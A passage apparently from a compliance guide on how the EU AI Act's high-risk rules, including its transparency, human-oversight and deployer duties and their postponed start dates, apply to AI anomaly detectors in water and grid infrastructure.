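| System in the draft examples | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Acts as a pressure sensor in the monitoring of drinking-water pressure | Yes |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages, as one precaution among several | No |
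| Finds anomalies in grid data as a basis for later improvements | No |
| Monitors grid communication networks solely for cyber threats | No |

Two of these systems warn control-room staff about the grid, but only one is high-risk. The Commission excludes the outage warning on the grounds that it is a precaution that safe operation does not depend on, and that a wrong warning does not itself create an outage. The second reason is weak, because an operator who believes a false warning may switch loads needlessly.

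The tank detector could count as a safety component, depending on the tank's other protection. If an independent high-level switch would still stop the inflow, the detector looks like one precaution among several. It would probably count as a safety component if the owner removed the switch and relied on the detector instead, because a missed alert could then endanger people. Owners should therefore record the detector's intended purpose and the protection that works without it. They should also check the final guidelines, because the Commission wrote its draft before the July amendment became law.

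The cybersecurity exclusion covers only systems used solely for cybersecurity. In the Commission's example, the system monitors network traffic, alerts security staff and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. A detector that reads tank levels and warns operators about both jammed sensors and intruders would probably not fit that description.

### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 require

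The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. An owner that builds its own detector is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Main duties | Application to the tank alert |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover accuracy, limitations, known risks and oversight measures. | State the detection and false-alert rates, and how the provider measured them |
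| 14, human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of overreliance, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it safely. | Show rival causes and checks, and provide an off switch |
| 26, deployers' duties | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system may present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. | Give the shift supervisor authority to switch off the alerts |

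None of these articles requires a particular method such as SHAP or verification of every alert by an operator. A provider could supply faithful attributions and still fall short of Article 14 if operators cannot tell when to disregard an alert. The operator trial would be good evidence of whether they can. Six months of logs would contain only one or two true tank alerts, so an owner who wants to measure precision should keep the logs for years.

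The July amendment postponed these three articles but did not otherwise change them. The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a city that runs its own waterworks may have to make even an old detector comply by then.

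Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers of AI systems in any risk class must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems, although they do not have to guarantee any particular level. Training operators on recorded false alerts would be a practical way to do this.

A buyer can ask for more than the law requires. McCann FitzGerald notes that critical entities can require compliance with the high-risk rules in their procurement documents, so they need not disclose their designation to a vendor.

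Electricity and nuclear operators must also satisfy their own regulators, whose rules can change separately from the AI Act. Before silent running begins, they should ask which current requirements cover control-room software and connections to the plant network, because even a detector that only reads data may need approval.
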